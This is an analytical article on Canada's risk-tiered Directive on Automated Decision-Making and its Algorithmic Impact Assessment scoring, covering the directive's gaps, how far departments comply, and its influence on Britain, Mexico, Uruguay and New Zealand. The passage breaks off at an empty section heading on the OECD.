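# Michael Karlin's risk-tiered approach to AI oversight and its influence abroad

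## Why did Karlin want obligations to rise with impact, and how does Canada's rule do it?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, binds federal departments that use software to make decisions about people or businesses, or to help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must score it on a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). Some duties apply to every system, while others become stricter as the level rises.

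Michael Karlin was an adviser at the Treasury Board Secretariat, the federal body that writes administrative rules for departments, when it drafted the directive. His author's note in the magazine Policy Options, from February 2018, says he specialized in the public policy side of artificial intelligence and automation. The Secretariat's rules are not statutes, but its slides for a later review of the directive describe such directives as mandatory requirements for how federal organizations operate.

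The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers administrative decisions, which it defines as those that an authorized official makes under legal powers and that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, gives examples such as assessing an application for a benefit, deciding whether a person may enter Canada, hiring a public servant, and authorizing a drug for sale. An automated decision system is any technology that makes such a decision or assists the official who does, whether or not it uses AI. A hand-written scoring formula counts if it stands in for an official's judgment, and so does a program that only summarizes a file for the officer who decides.

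### The case for tiers

Karlin's published argument is more general than the design that followed. In his *Policy Options* article, he listed what government could gain from AI, such as round-the-clock service and earlier warning of threats to health. He weighed these benefits against a 2015 Carnegie Mellon study, which found that Google's advertising system was less likely to show high-paying jobs to women than to men. He also noted that the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, had called for limits on AI in public decisions about health, welfare or liberty. He concluded that government should take "intentional and careful steps" and learn as it went, rather than adopt the technology blindly or wait.

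The trade-off Karlin explained most fully concerns disclosure. If a department reveals too little about how an algorithm reaches decisions, people cannot effectively challenge decisions about themselves, but revealing too much can show people how to beat the algorithm and defraud the program. He offered no formula for balancing the two and expected the balance to be harder to keep than to reach. He did not propose impact levels in the article or argue that duties should grow with the stakes. Tiers would suit his careful steps well enough, since a department could gain experience on minor systems first, but he did not make that argument in print.

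Karlin's department made the explicit case in a white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, which went through twelve numbered versions between July 2017 and April 2018. In the last version, the Government of Canada (2018) observed that more than 140 federal institutions run programs, some critical to people's basic well-being, the economy or the state, and others less important. It asked whether the non-critical programs should have the same rigorous governance as the critical ones. The department tentatively proposed building a tool for institutions to assess how much automation suited a program, then linking its governance guidance to the resulting risk score.

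An earlier draft had included a "risk test" as an appendix. The drafters removed it in November 2017, noting in the version history that it belonged in a directive. The note is good evidence that the department already had in mind a scored test within a binding rule about seventeen months before the directive took effect. A research chair at Université Laval describes the same sequence, from white paper to expert consultation to a first impact assessment in March 2018.

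It is uncertain how much of this was Karlin's work. The white paper raises the same worry about disclosure and manipulation as his article, but people in one office share arguments. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a research paper on such tools, provides firmer evidence by citing "Karlin and Corriveau 2018" for the Canadian requirement. The citation links Karlin and a colleague to the questionnaire but does not show that he wrote the four levels, so the argument for them is best credited to the department.

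Tiers also had a basis in Canadian administrative law that was independent of AI. Officials owe people procedural fairness, and under the definition in the directive's April 2023 text, the law requires more of a decision-making process as the decision becomes more significant for someone's rights and interests. An official deciding whether a person may stay in the country has always had to take more care than one renewing a routine permit. On this view, the impact levels apply an existing legal scale to software.

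Outside government, the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, reached a similar position in *Governing AI* (2019). It argued that the risks of AI vary so much by application that neither a permissive approach nor a precautionary one suits them all. The Forum wanted more extensive oversight than the directive provides, including a separate agency for algorithm impact assessment.

The reasoning was probably practical. If the same rules applied to every system, rules strict enough for border decisions would force a department to hire outside reviewers before it could sort grant applications by complexity, while rules light enough for the grant program would let a border system run with hardly any scrutiny. Tiers solve this problem but create another, because someone has to decide which tier each system belongs in.

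### How the questionnaire produces a level

Noel Corriveau, a Justice Department lawyer on assignment to the Treasury Board Secretariat, described the unfinished tool in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2018), a workshop proposal for the machine-learning conference then called NIPS. He began with public distrust, citing an Ipsos poll from that May in which only 28 percent of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI to carry out policies such as who can immigrate. His team wanted to replace the usual long written assessment with an electronic survey. Each answer would add or remove risk under five headings: the effect on people and businesses, the effect on government operations, the complexity of the system, data management, and procedural fairness. The total would give a level from 1 to 4, with requirements to match. Whether the decision rests on objective criteria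 or leaves room for discretion mattered "a lot" to the team, Corriveau wrote.

In the present version, departments instead answer 65 risk questions in six areas, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, groups served) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it) | 9 | 17 |
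| Algorithm (can it explain its outputs, does it keep learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (type of decision) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, income, reversibility, duration) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, security class, bias) | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The sum is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions cover what the department has done about the risks: whom it consulted, how it checks data quality and protects personal information, whether the system leaves an audit trail, and how people can contest a result. The answers produce a separate mitigation score of at most 77.

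Mitigation then has an all-or-nothing effect. If the mitigation score reaches 80 percent of its maximum, which is 61.6 points, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw impact score. Below that threshold it deducts nothing. Writing *R* for the raw impact score and *M* for the mitigation score:

- current score = 0.85 × *R* if *M* ÷ 77 is at least 0.8, and otherwise *R*
- score percentage = 100 × current score ÷ 169

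A result of 0 to 25 percent means level I, 26 to 50 percent level II, 51 to 75 percent level III, and 76 to 100 percent level IV.

A hypothetical system reads applications for a small-business grant and recommends refusals. Its risk answers total 90 of 169 points, or 53 percent, which puts it at level III. Its mitigation answers total 65 of 77 points, or 84 percent, so the department may deduct 15 percent from the risk score. The deduction of 13.5 points lowers the current score to 76.5, or 45 percent of 169, which moves the system to level II. If the mitigation answers had totaled 60 points (78 percent), there would have been no deduction and the system would have stayed at level III.

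The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is in the lower part of its level's range. For example, a system with a raw score between 51 and roughly 59 percent can drop from Level III to Level II. Systems that score above about 88 percent stay at Level IV however good their safeguards are.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the second result. Only a new assessment with updated information can lower a system's impact level; meeting the obligations that come with the level does not.

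### What separates level I from level IV

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat revised the directive in April 2023 and again in June 2025. Before the second revision, it circulated *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) for consultation, which sets the draft changes beside the 2023 wording. The amended directive differs from the draft in some places. For instance, the duty to consult lawyers is in subsection 6.3.12 of the current directive but was in 6.3.10 of the draft. The draft column below therefore shows the direction of the 2025 revision, but its wording may differ from the rule in force.

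| Duty | Level I, April 2023 | Level I, November 2024 draft | Level IV, April 2023 | Level IV, November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice in every channel, plus published documentation on the system | Notice in every channel, pointing to a published explanation |
| Explanation | Published general account of common results | Published general account of how the system works | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | The same, with the main factors and how officers used the output, plus the published account |
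| Peer review | None | None | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | At least two experts; no journal option |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision and reviews the output for accuracy |
| Approval to operate | None | Assistant deputy minister | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

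An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of the program. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so approval for a level IV system comes from outside the department.

Compared with the 2023 text, the draft would narrow the gap between the lowest and highest tiers, mostly by adding requirements at level I. In 2023 a department with a level I system had to give the public a general explanation and do little else on this list. Under the draft it would also have to post a notice, train its staff and get a senior official's signature. The draft would still not require peer review at level I, or Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a project affects different groups in the population.

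Some duties have never depended on the impact level. Every department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test and monitor the system's results, and offer people any applicable means of recourse. The level determines only which additional duties apply.

Both texts have only two rules on human involvement, one for levels I and II and another for levels III and IV. The line between II and III therefore matters most to an applicant, because below it a machine may decide alone. In the invented grant program, a strong mitigation score shortened the paperwork and removed the requirement that a person make the final decision. It also removed the need for approval from the deputy head, the department's top official. Much of that score could have come from privacy measures and data checks, which are worth having but do not replace an officer who reads the file.

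The department saw early that requiring a human decision has its own weakness. In the white paper, the Government of Canada warned that officers would have to bring themselves to question a recommendation that looks authoritative, and would need enough information to do so. It suggested making them record why they departed from the system's recommendation. The 2024 draft adopted part of this idea by requiring departments to document human overrides and use them to find faults in the system.

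### Whether the score sorts systems correctly

Tiers are worthwhile only if requirements are light for minor systems and demanding for serious ones. Canada's rule does save work on minor systems, but less than the table suggests, because departments must complete the questionnaire for every system in scope before they know its level. An archived early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions and took 35 minutes. The current one has 106, and the Secretariat recommends that a team from several disciplines complete it, with help from privacy officials and diversity specialists. A department with a trivial system still avoids expert review, which the Secretariat's guidance expects to take one to three months.

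The second half depends on the scoring, which Corriveau called "our greatest challenge" in 2018. His team had tried two methods, was satisfied with neither, and wanted conference participants to run real cases through the tool to see whether the levels came out right. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reported that the designers had since updated the criteria, the requirements and the scoring algorithm, and that the responsible team regards the tool as a work in progress. Because of these changes, a system's level depends partly on the year in which the department assessed it.

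Despite the name "impact level," most of the score in the current version comes from questions about other things. Impact questions supply 52 of the 169 points, fewer than data questions do. A system with the highest possible marks for project, decision and impact would have 82 points, or 49 percent, and would still be at level II. In practice it would almost certainly handle personal information and pick up enough points elsewhere to reach level III. To reach level IV, it would also need about half of the 87 points available for system, algorithm and data. A simple, well-understood program that works from tidy records could therefore make irreversible decisions about people and remain at level III. It would need one outside reviewer instead of the two required at level IV, and would not have to go to the Treasury Board.

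Counting opaque software and poor data towards the risk score is defensible because they make mistakes more likely, and a sensible measure of risk includes likelihood as well as severity. However, adding the two together allows a low mark for one to offset a high mark for the other. The 2023 directive described its levels only by the effects of the decision, with level IV reserved for impacts that are often "irreversible and perpetual". The 2024 draft added the context, the type of technology and the data to each description, which brought the descriptions closer to what the questionnaire measures.

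Missing knowledge also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. Suppose a system would score 88 points with full information, which is 52 percent and level III. If its team cannot answer one question worth four points, the total falls to 84, just under 50 percent, and the system is rated level II. The team can correct this in the second assessment, before the system goes into use, if it has found the answer by then.

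Peer reviewers are the main independent check on a department's answers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), their first task is to compare those answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But departments must commission a review only at level II and above, so the error most important to catch, wrongly scoring a serious system at level I, can escape review. The remaining check is publication, which lets anyone outside government read the answers and dispute them.

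## What does the Canadian model leave out, and do departments follow it?

Anyone can dispute a published score, but departments only have to produce scores for systems that the directive covers. The first version covered only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and used for administrative decisions in services to clients outside government. It exempted national security systems.

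### What the original limits excluded

Limiting the directive to administrative decisions left out software that guides officials without deciding anyone's case. Canadian police, for example, used a face-matching tool from the American company Clearview AI until the public found out and privacy advocates objected. *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* (Reevely, 2021), an article on the business news site The Logic, reported on an unpublished internal review of the directive from March 2021. The reviewers noted that the directive would not have covered Clearview's tool because the tool made no decisions itself.

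Because the directive was restricted to external services, it covered employment insurance and passports but not hiring, promotion or performance reviews. National Defence could therefore use two AI services to look for job applicants in a diversity recruitment campaign without assessing either service. The restriction also excluded some harmless uses, such as Reevely's example of software that predicts how much fuel fishery patrol boats will need.

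In its current guide on scope, the Government of Canada describes national security systems as serving various security goals, with different levels of risk and secrecy, so the exemption for them extends well beyond the most secret programs.

The cutoff date exempted older software until a department significantly modified it. This exemption may matter for Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can decide faster. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recounts complaints from immigration lawyers that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and issued generic refusals. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI, and makes no decisions. That would not exempt Chinook, because the directive covers any software that assists the deciding officer. A better argument is that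 Chinook predates the cutoff, provided the department has not significantly changed it since April 2020.

The directive also leaves out some institutions. It binds about 97, but the Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses nearly every adult's taxes, is exempt because of the statute that created it. The Canadian Armed Forces fall outside the legal definition of a department, although National Defence falls inside it. The 2023 text also excluded Agents of Parliament, independent watchdogs such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

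### What the critics changed

Criticism of these limits began in the month the directive took effect. Karanicolas (2019), in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, called the directive's transparency provisions a "game-changer" for public debate. But he wanted a wider scope and a formal procedure for people and communities to complain about biased or otherwise faulty results.

Officials inside the Treasury Board Secretariat came to agree with him about scope. The 2021 draft that Reevely obtained and the later *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, both warned in almost the same words that excluding internal services could damage public trust, so they are best read as two stages of one argument rather than as independent findings. The later report carries a disclaimer that it gives the position of the Secretariat's data and AI policy team,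 not the government's official view.

The team mainly argued that the directive's own logic supports a wider scope. Decisions about recruitment and pay have legal significance for the employee, so they can count as administrative decisions. If the purpose is to protect people from unfair automated decisions, it should not matter whether they work for the government. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made the same point to Reevely and said she had seen the problem from the beginning.

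The government accepted this criticism. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the rule to internal services such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. Departments had until 25 April 2024 to make existing systems comply with the new measures. The amendments also required departments to test models for bias, whereas the earlier text had covered only the data that models learn from.

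A second change concerned the word "recommend". The directive had applied to systems that "recommend or make" an administrative decision. Bitar and colleagues found that "recommend" seemed to set a high bar, which led people to conclude that software with a smaller part in the decision was exempt. The Secretariat had meant to include even a program that only recognizes text in a client's documents. Since 2023 the directive has covered any system used to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client".

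The new wording probably covers a tool like Clearview's, at least when a federal department uses it to pick out a suspect. The current guide lists facial recognition that singles out people for extra scrutiny among the activities covered, and it treats opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. Software that predicts where crime will occur is harder to fit under the wording, because it assesses places rather than clients. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) had already warned in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the AI Now Institute's proposal for public agencies, that a definition built around profiling individuals may miss policing tools that focus on locations.

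John Weigelt of Microsoft worried, by contrast, that the rule would cover too much. He told the House of Commons ethics committee, in the parliament that ended in 2019, that the wording seemed to apply to website localization. His example, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, was a site that appears in French because the visitor is in Quebec. As he read the text, this would require a risk assessment and a notice to the public.

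Weigelt was right that the directive defines an automated decision system very broadly. But the directive also requires an administrative decision, and a site's default language does not determine a visitor's rights as long as the visitor can switch. Even if the directive had applied, such a system would almost certainly have been rated level I, which at the time carried no duty to give notice. Reisman and colleagues had raised a similar concern, arguing that an agency should not have to assess the spell-checker an official uses on her notes.

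The current guide lists most such cases as out of scope, including spam filters, chatbots that direct people to government websites, and programs that check whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. It also exempts software that applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, on the ground that no judgment is involved. This is reasonable for the rule itself, but a program can apply a clear rule to a wrong date of birth, and no one will have assessed it for that risk.

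### Gaps that remain after the fourth review

The fourth review led to the amended directive of June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of consultation slides, proposed ending the exclusion of Agents of Parliament. The guide on scope, dated 24 June 2025, does not list them among the excluded institutions, which suggests that the change went through. The tax agency and the armed forces are still listed as excluded.

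The 2020 cutoff remains as well. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting an American AI risk standard to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems. Since the guide keeps the cutoff, this deadline probably applies to systems acquired after April 2020 that had to meet the new requirements. An older system comes under the directive if the department upgrades its analytical capabilities or uses it on a different group of clients. Security patches do not bring an older system under the directive, and neither does retraining its model, unless the retraining significantly affects what the system can do.

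National security systems are still exempt, but the Government of Canada now advises, though does not require, departments to meet every requirement that would not harm security. It notes that departments can sometimes publish assessments of these systems because the questionnaire avoids sensitive details. Research and experiments are also exempt, but a pilot is covered as soon as its results contribute to decisions about real clients. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a central review board for an exception.

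The Secretariat also proposed listing unacceptable uses in a separate directive. Examples included social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and acting against someone solely because of a predicted likelihood of crime. Tiers alone cannot exclude such uses, since even a level IV system may operate with the Treasury Board's approval. Another proposal loosened the requirements by dropping the duty to release source code that the government owns. Officials reasoned that no other government source code had to be released any longer.

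### Departments assess themselves

Within its scope, the directive depends on the department that wants to use a system to score it honestly and competently. The department's officials have an interest in a low impact level, which brings fewer reviewers and easier approval. That interest can affect even an honest score, because the score depends partly on how officials describe the system's role.

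The ArriveCAN border app, for example, checked whether travellers to Canada had the required vaccinations during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada* (Daly, 2023) explains that the app scored low on impact because a negative result led to a manual check by an officer, who could correct any error. Daly accepts this reasoning because the law, not the app, set the entry rules. He also observes that a negative result could in practice keep someone from boarding a plane or train. An officer's correction at the border would have come too late for that traveller.

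The peer reviewer who should catch a doubtful score may have close ties to the department. Under the 2023 text, the single expert required at levels II and III could work for another federal institution or be a contractor. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends, but does not require, including affected groups in consultations on peer review where possible.

AI Now's 2018 proposal also began with self-assessment but added outside checks. AI Now feared that without oversight, agencies would treat the assessment as a formality and then forget about it.

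| Step | AI Now proposal, 2018 | Canada's directive, April 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Before the agency acquires the system | Before the system goes into use |
| Public comment | A comment period on the agency's disclosures and self-assessment | No comment period |
| Outside scrutiny | Access for external researchers once the system is running | Expert review from level II; the government may authorize outside audits of proprietary software |
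| Challenge | The public can contest a poor assessment before an oversight body or a court | Clients can use any existing recourse against the decision |
| Renewal | On a regular schedule, for example every two years, with new comments and challenges | On a schedule the department sets, and when the system's function or scope changes |

By the time a Canadian department publishes its assessment, it may have signed a contract and built the system, and critics are then asking it to abandon something it has already paid for. AI Now wanted the debate to happen while the agency could still reject the system. This would slow down purchasing, and the proposal relied on each agency's definition of an automated decision system to exclude trivial software.

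The larger difference is that the directive offers no procedure for arguing that a department scored its software too low, although someone refused a visa can contest the refusal itself. Karanicolas asked for something close to such a procedure in 2019. In the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed that departments document complaints and unexpected effects and use them to correct faults, but under that proposal each department would still judge its own system.

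### How many systems have assessments

The number of published assessments has grown slowly. Reevely counted two in October 2021, when Scassa complained to him that the draft review contained no data on how the directive was working and asked, "Is anyone using it?" Bitar and colleagues counted five during the third review, which the Secretariat dates to 2022–23. There were 22 by August 2024, according to Kaye, who wrote for the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group.

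The low numbers do not prove that departments broke the rule. Bitar and colleagues attributed the slow start partly to the 2020 cutoff and partly to the pandemic, which drew staff away to other work. They also thought many institutions may not have known about the directive. Daly's survey, which drew on published assessments and on web searches from 2021, suggests another possible reason: federal technology rarely if ever replaced human decisions and tended to be used for purposes other than granting benefits or legal status. But his sources could show only what departments had chosen to make public.

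*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a harsher figure from a Western University research centre, which found that only 4 percent of 303 automated tools, or about a dozen, had publicly available government assessments. As reported there, the figure does not separate tools that the directive covers from those it does not, so it measures how few assessments are public rather than how often departments disobey the directive.

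The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has enforced the directive lightly. Penalties for breaking the rules range from extra training to fines for individuals, but at the time of the third review the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. The directive was also unclear about when departments had to publish their assessments, so a department could delay its assessment until well into a system's life. The 2023 amendments fixed this by requiring publication before launch. For the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed that a senior official sign a statement of compliance for each system and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The summary would still depend on departments' own accounts, but it would show which departments had reported.

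Benoit Deshaies, a Secretariat official who helped write the third review, told Kaye in March 2024 that the published assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Information technology staff had often completed the early ones, and he doubted that people without a background in law or human rights could complete them well. Departments may ask his team for help but do not have to. Deshaies helps run the process he was judging, so his admission that quality is uneven is more credible than his view that it has improved.

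William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, gave Kaye the view of someone who uses the assessments. Nearly half of the 22 concerned the immigration department, and these were the main public source of information about systems that affected his clients. Tao has criticized the process, but he was surprised that the department published a study of one tool's effects by gender and age along with its assessment of the tool, which triages applications to an international youth work program. Lawyers had requested such studies before with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants.

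Applicants without a lawyer seem to get less from publication. Das and colleagues compared the assessment and peer review of the department's triage system for visitor visas with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents stressed transparency and limited impacts, while applicants tried to work out the reasons for decisions from one another's cases. Long waits also disrupted their lives in ways the assessment did not adequately capture. Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, and people would complain about delays and refusals even if no software were involved. But the comparison does show that a department can publish what the directive requires and still leave applicants unsure how their own files were handled.

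### The AI register and AI agents

In November 2025 the government released its first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. It covers some software that the directive does not, including a fraud detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency. In principle, it could also provide a list of systems to compare with the counts of assessments, which currently lack one.

So far it does this poorly. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments among the entries, but 44 percent of the systems were still in development and would not need a published assessment yet. About 86 percent were meant for government employees. The directive can still cover these systems, since an officer may use an internal tool to decide a client's case. One entry describes a border agency tool that matches names to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information.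 According to the guide on scope, the directive covers this kind of matching when the results go to an officer making an administrative decision. Whether the agency must publish an assessment therefore depends on facts such as the tool's age and whether it counts as a national security system. The entry also includes almost no information about how officers check the flags.

Chinook does not appear in the register under that name. The way the government compiled the register may explain some omissions. The OECD, which catalogues national AI policies, describes the register as an early version assembled from existing sources, such as published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. Systems that no one had assessed or asked about could easily be missing, and a register would be most useful for those systems.

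AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text, make it harder to determine where the directive applies. In May 2026 the Canadian government published its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which tells departments to always ask whether the directive applies. Its examples show why the answer may be unclear. An agent might check applications for completeness, which can be clerical work outside the directive, and then summarize the files and recommend what to do, which the directive covers when the work concerns an administrative decision.

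The guide also warns that employees under work pressure may begin to treat an agent's rankings or recommendations as decisions. It advises departments to limit what an agent can access, keep logs that the agent cannot alter, and occasionally have experts do the same tasks by hand for comparison. These precautions would help with any system that assists an officer, but they are guidance and add nothing to the directive's obligations. An agent that started as a clerical aid has no impact assessment to update, so its users would have to notice for themselves that it had begun to influence decisions.

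## Which governments and researchers abroad used the Canadian model?

Uruguay's digital agency adapted the Canadian software, Mexico's federal government based an official guide on the directive, and a member of Britain's House of Lords modelled a bill on it. A review in New Zealand suggested the questionnaire as a template, but the government then commissioned a different design. None of these efforts appears to have given officials a duty as firm as the one Canadian departments have.

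Other governments have policies that only resemble Canada's. Chile's AI plans, for example, included a risk-based system for categorizing AI, according to *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022), a study of Latin America by the OECD and CAF, the region's development bank. The study does not connect this plan to Canada. Regulators sorted risks into levels long before 2019, so resemblance alone is poor evidence of influence.

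### The British bill

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced his bill on automated decisions by public bodies in September 2024. He has said he based it on the Canadian directive, and the wording supports this. The directive's stated objective is to reduce risks and arrive at "more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions". The bill's purpose, as quoted in the law firm Wiggin's *AI in the Public Sector*, includes "efficient, fair, accurate, consistent, and interpretable decisions", which adds "fair" to the directive's four adjectives and keeps them in the same order.

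Clement-Jones had first tried to amend a data protection bill to make automated decisions in the public sector safe, responsible and transparent. Two British legal organizations, JUSTICE and Public Law Project (2024), backed his amendments in March 2024, but the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election.

Clement-Jones's own bill would have required public authorities to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the same name Canada uses. The main difference was legal force. Canada's requirement comes from an administrative rule that ministers can rewrite without a vote in Parliament, while Clement-Jones wanted an Act. According to UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, the bill would also have made transparency standards compulsory. Wiggin's summary also mentions an independent dispute resolution service, which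 Canada's directive lacks.

The bill passed the House of Lords. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes debates, Clement-Jones moved its final stage there on 7 February 2025, and the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose had told the House that his party strongly agreed with the bill's aims. But the House of Commons gave the bill only a formal first reading, and Westminster Brief, a tracking site, shows no activity after 7 February. According to UK Parliament, by September 2025 the bill had not become law, been withdrawn or been defeated. It has almost certainly lapsed since, because bills from individual members lapse at the end of a parliamentary session and this one belonged to the 2024–26 session.

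Few private members' bills become law, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *New Private Members Bill on AI in the public sector*, although they can affect other legislation indirectly. The British bill is good evidence that a legislator used the Canadian text, but it created no duty for any public authority.

### Mexico's guide

Mexico published its guide in November 2018, five months before Canada's directive took effect. According to the OECD and CAF study, the guide is based on the directive and its questionnaire, so Mexico must have worked from Canadian drafts.

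Mexico scored a system in five categories: data, process, autonomy and functions, impact on people and companies, and impact on government operations. These are close to the five headings Corriveau described in 2018. Canada later moved to six risk areas, so Mexico seems to have kept an early version of the Canadian design.

Mexico kept the four levels but calculated them differently. It multiplied each answer's score by a factor based on how many areas the answer affected, such as physical or mental health, the user's experience and the agency's reputation. A system reached level IV if at least two dimensions, including the socio-economic one, rated high or very high. High ratings should be harder to offset under this rule than in Canada's single total, because a good result on one dimension does not cancel high ratings on two others.

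The duties at level IV also differed. The Mexican column below follows the summary by OECD and CAF.

| Duty at level IV | Canada, April 2023 text | Mexico, 2018 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Review before launch | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Agency reports ethical concerns, risks and possible unplanned uses to the Digital Government Unit |
| Permission | Treasury Board approval | Registration with the Digital Government Unit |
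| Final decision | A human makes it | No rule listed |
| Testing in use | Department monitors results | Agency tests robustness, reliability and integrity every quarter |
| Explanation | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | Clear and timely explanation of how and why the system reached the decision |
| Published results | Information on effectiveness and efficiency | The same, every six months |

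Mexico set firmer deadlines than Canada for testing and reporting but left out the strongest Canadian controls. Its list required an agency to register a level IV system and research its effects, but did not require a cabinet committee to approve the system or an official to make the final decision.

Agencies probably never had to follow the guide. The OECD's database entry, *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, classes it as self-regulation and records no evaluation. The administration that wrote the guide left office within weeks of publishing it, and in 2022 the OECD and CAF could not tell whether it still had support at the top of government.

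### Uruguay's translation

The clearest proof of copying is a 2021 form, *Formulario para nueva solución*, in which Uruguay's digital government agency, Agesic, registered a program called "AIA-uruguay". Agesic named the Government of Canada as the developer and described the Uruguayan changes as mainly a translation into Spanish. The program kept the survey, the weighting of answers and the final result. The form dates the program to 2019 but has only a dash in the field for time in production, so it shows that the Canadian program was adapted but not that any agency used the new version.

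Uruguay's interest in Canada went beyond the code. The working group behind its AI strategy began by studying countries including Canada and Italy, which Agesic called pioneers.

In November 2020 Agesic also published a written version, *Guía para la evaluación del Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA)*. It has 48 questions, half of them about data quality and procedural fairness. Managers must state, for instance, whether a decision's effects are reversible, how long they will last, and whether the audit trail identifies the authority named in legislation. One question shows that the guide drew on Canada's questionnaire, which asks about Gender-based Analysis Plus. The Uruguayan version asks whether the team will do a gender-based analysis "in addition to" the data, which looks like a translator's misreading of "Plus".

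Agesic's written guide dropped the points, the impact levels and the duties that follow from an answer. Instead, Agesic recommended that everyone on the project meet afterwards to discuss the results. The guide was meant for systems that use machine learning, whereas Canada's directive also covers simpler software. Agesic offered it as a model, so managers were not required to follow it.

A discussion may reveal problems that are hidden in a total score, but the team can still decide that nothing needs to change. Canada's score, even if it is flawed, triggers obligations that the project team did not choose.

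### New Zealand's separate design

The evidence that New Zealand used the Canadian model is weaker, because officials cited the Canadian tool but did not document adapting it. The country's Algorithm Charter, a voluntary set of commitments for government agencies, started in July 2020 with a simple grid. Agencies used the grid to rate an algorithm as low, medium or high risk, based on the likelihood of harm and the size of its impact.

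Many agencies found the grid too crude, according to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), which the consulting firm Taylor Fry carried out. The reviewers suggested a more detailed tool and wrote that Canada's prototype "could serve as a template". They compared it with Australian and British principles, which came with only high-level advice on implementation. But they warned that fully assessing every algorithm might be too onerous.

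The reviewers described all these foreign frameworks as typically non-binding. This was an important mistake in Canada's case, because the questionnaire was already mandatory for federal departments within the directive's scope.

Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, released its own toolkit in December 2023. The government announcement *Is this algorithm harmful?* (data.govt.nz) presents the toolkit as a response to the review's request for a better tool. The government credits Frith Tweedie of the consultancy Simply Privacy with creating the process. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023) lists Canada's questionnaire among about 30 references, which also include Microsoft templates and the EU's proposed AI Act. Tweedie may well have taken ideas from the questionnaire, but the list does not show which ones.

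The toolkit also adds a screening step. Agencies first answer a few questions about whether an algorithm could have a "material impact" on people, and only those that answer "yes" or "unsure" go on to the full questionnaire. The guide's example is software that turns handwriting into text. An agency digitizing an archive could stop after the screening, while one processing application forms should continue, because the software might misread some people's handwriting and hurt their chances. Canadian departments must complete the full questionnaire for any system within the directive's scope, however trivial.

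After the questionnaire, the agency writes a report on the risks and controls and gives an overall rating, according to Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit*. Agencies can adopt all or part of the process. The white paper *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery* reports that no agency has published a completed assessment and attributes this to the lack of enforcement. Agencies may have completed some privately, since the toolkit's forms are for internal use.

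### The OECD as distributor and audience

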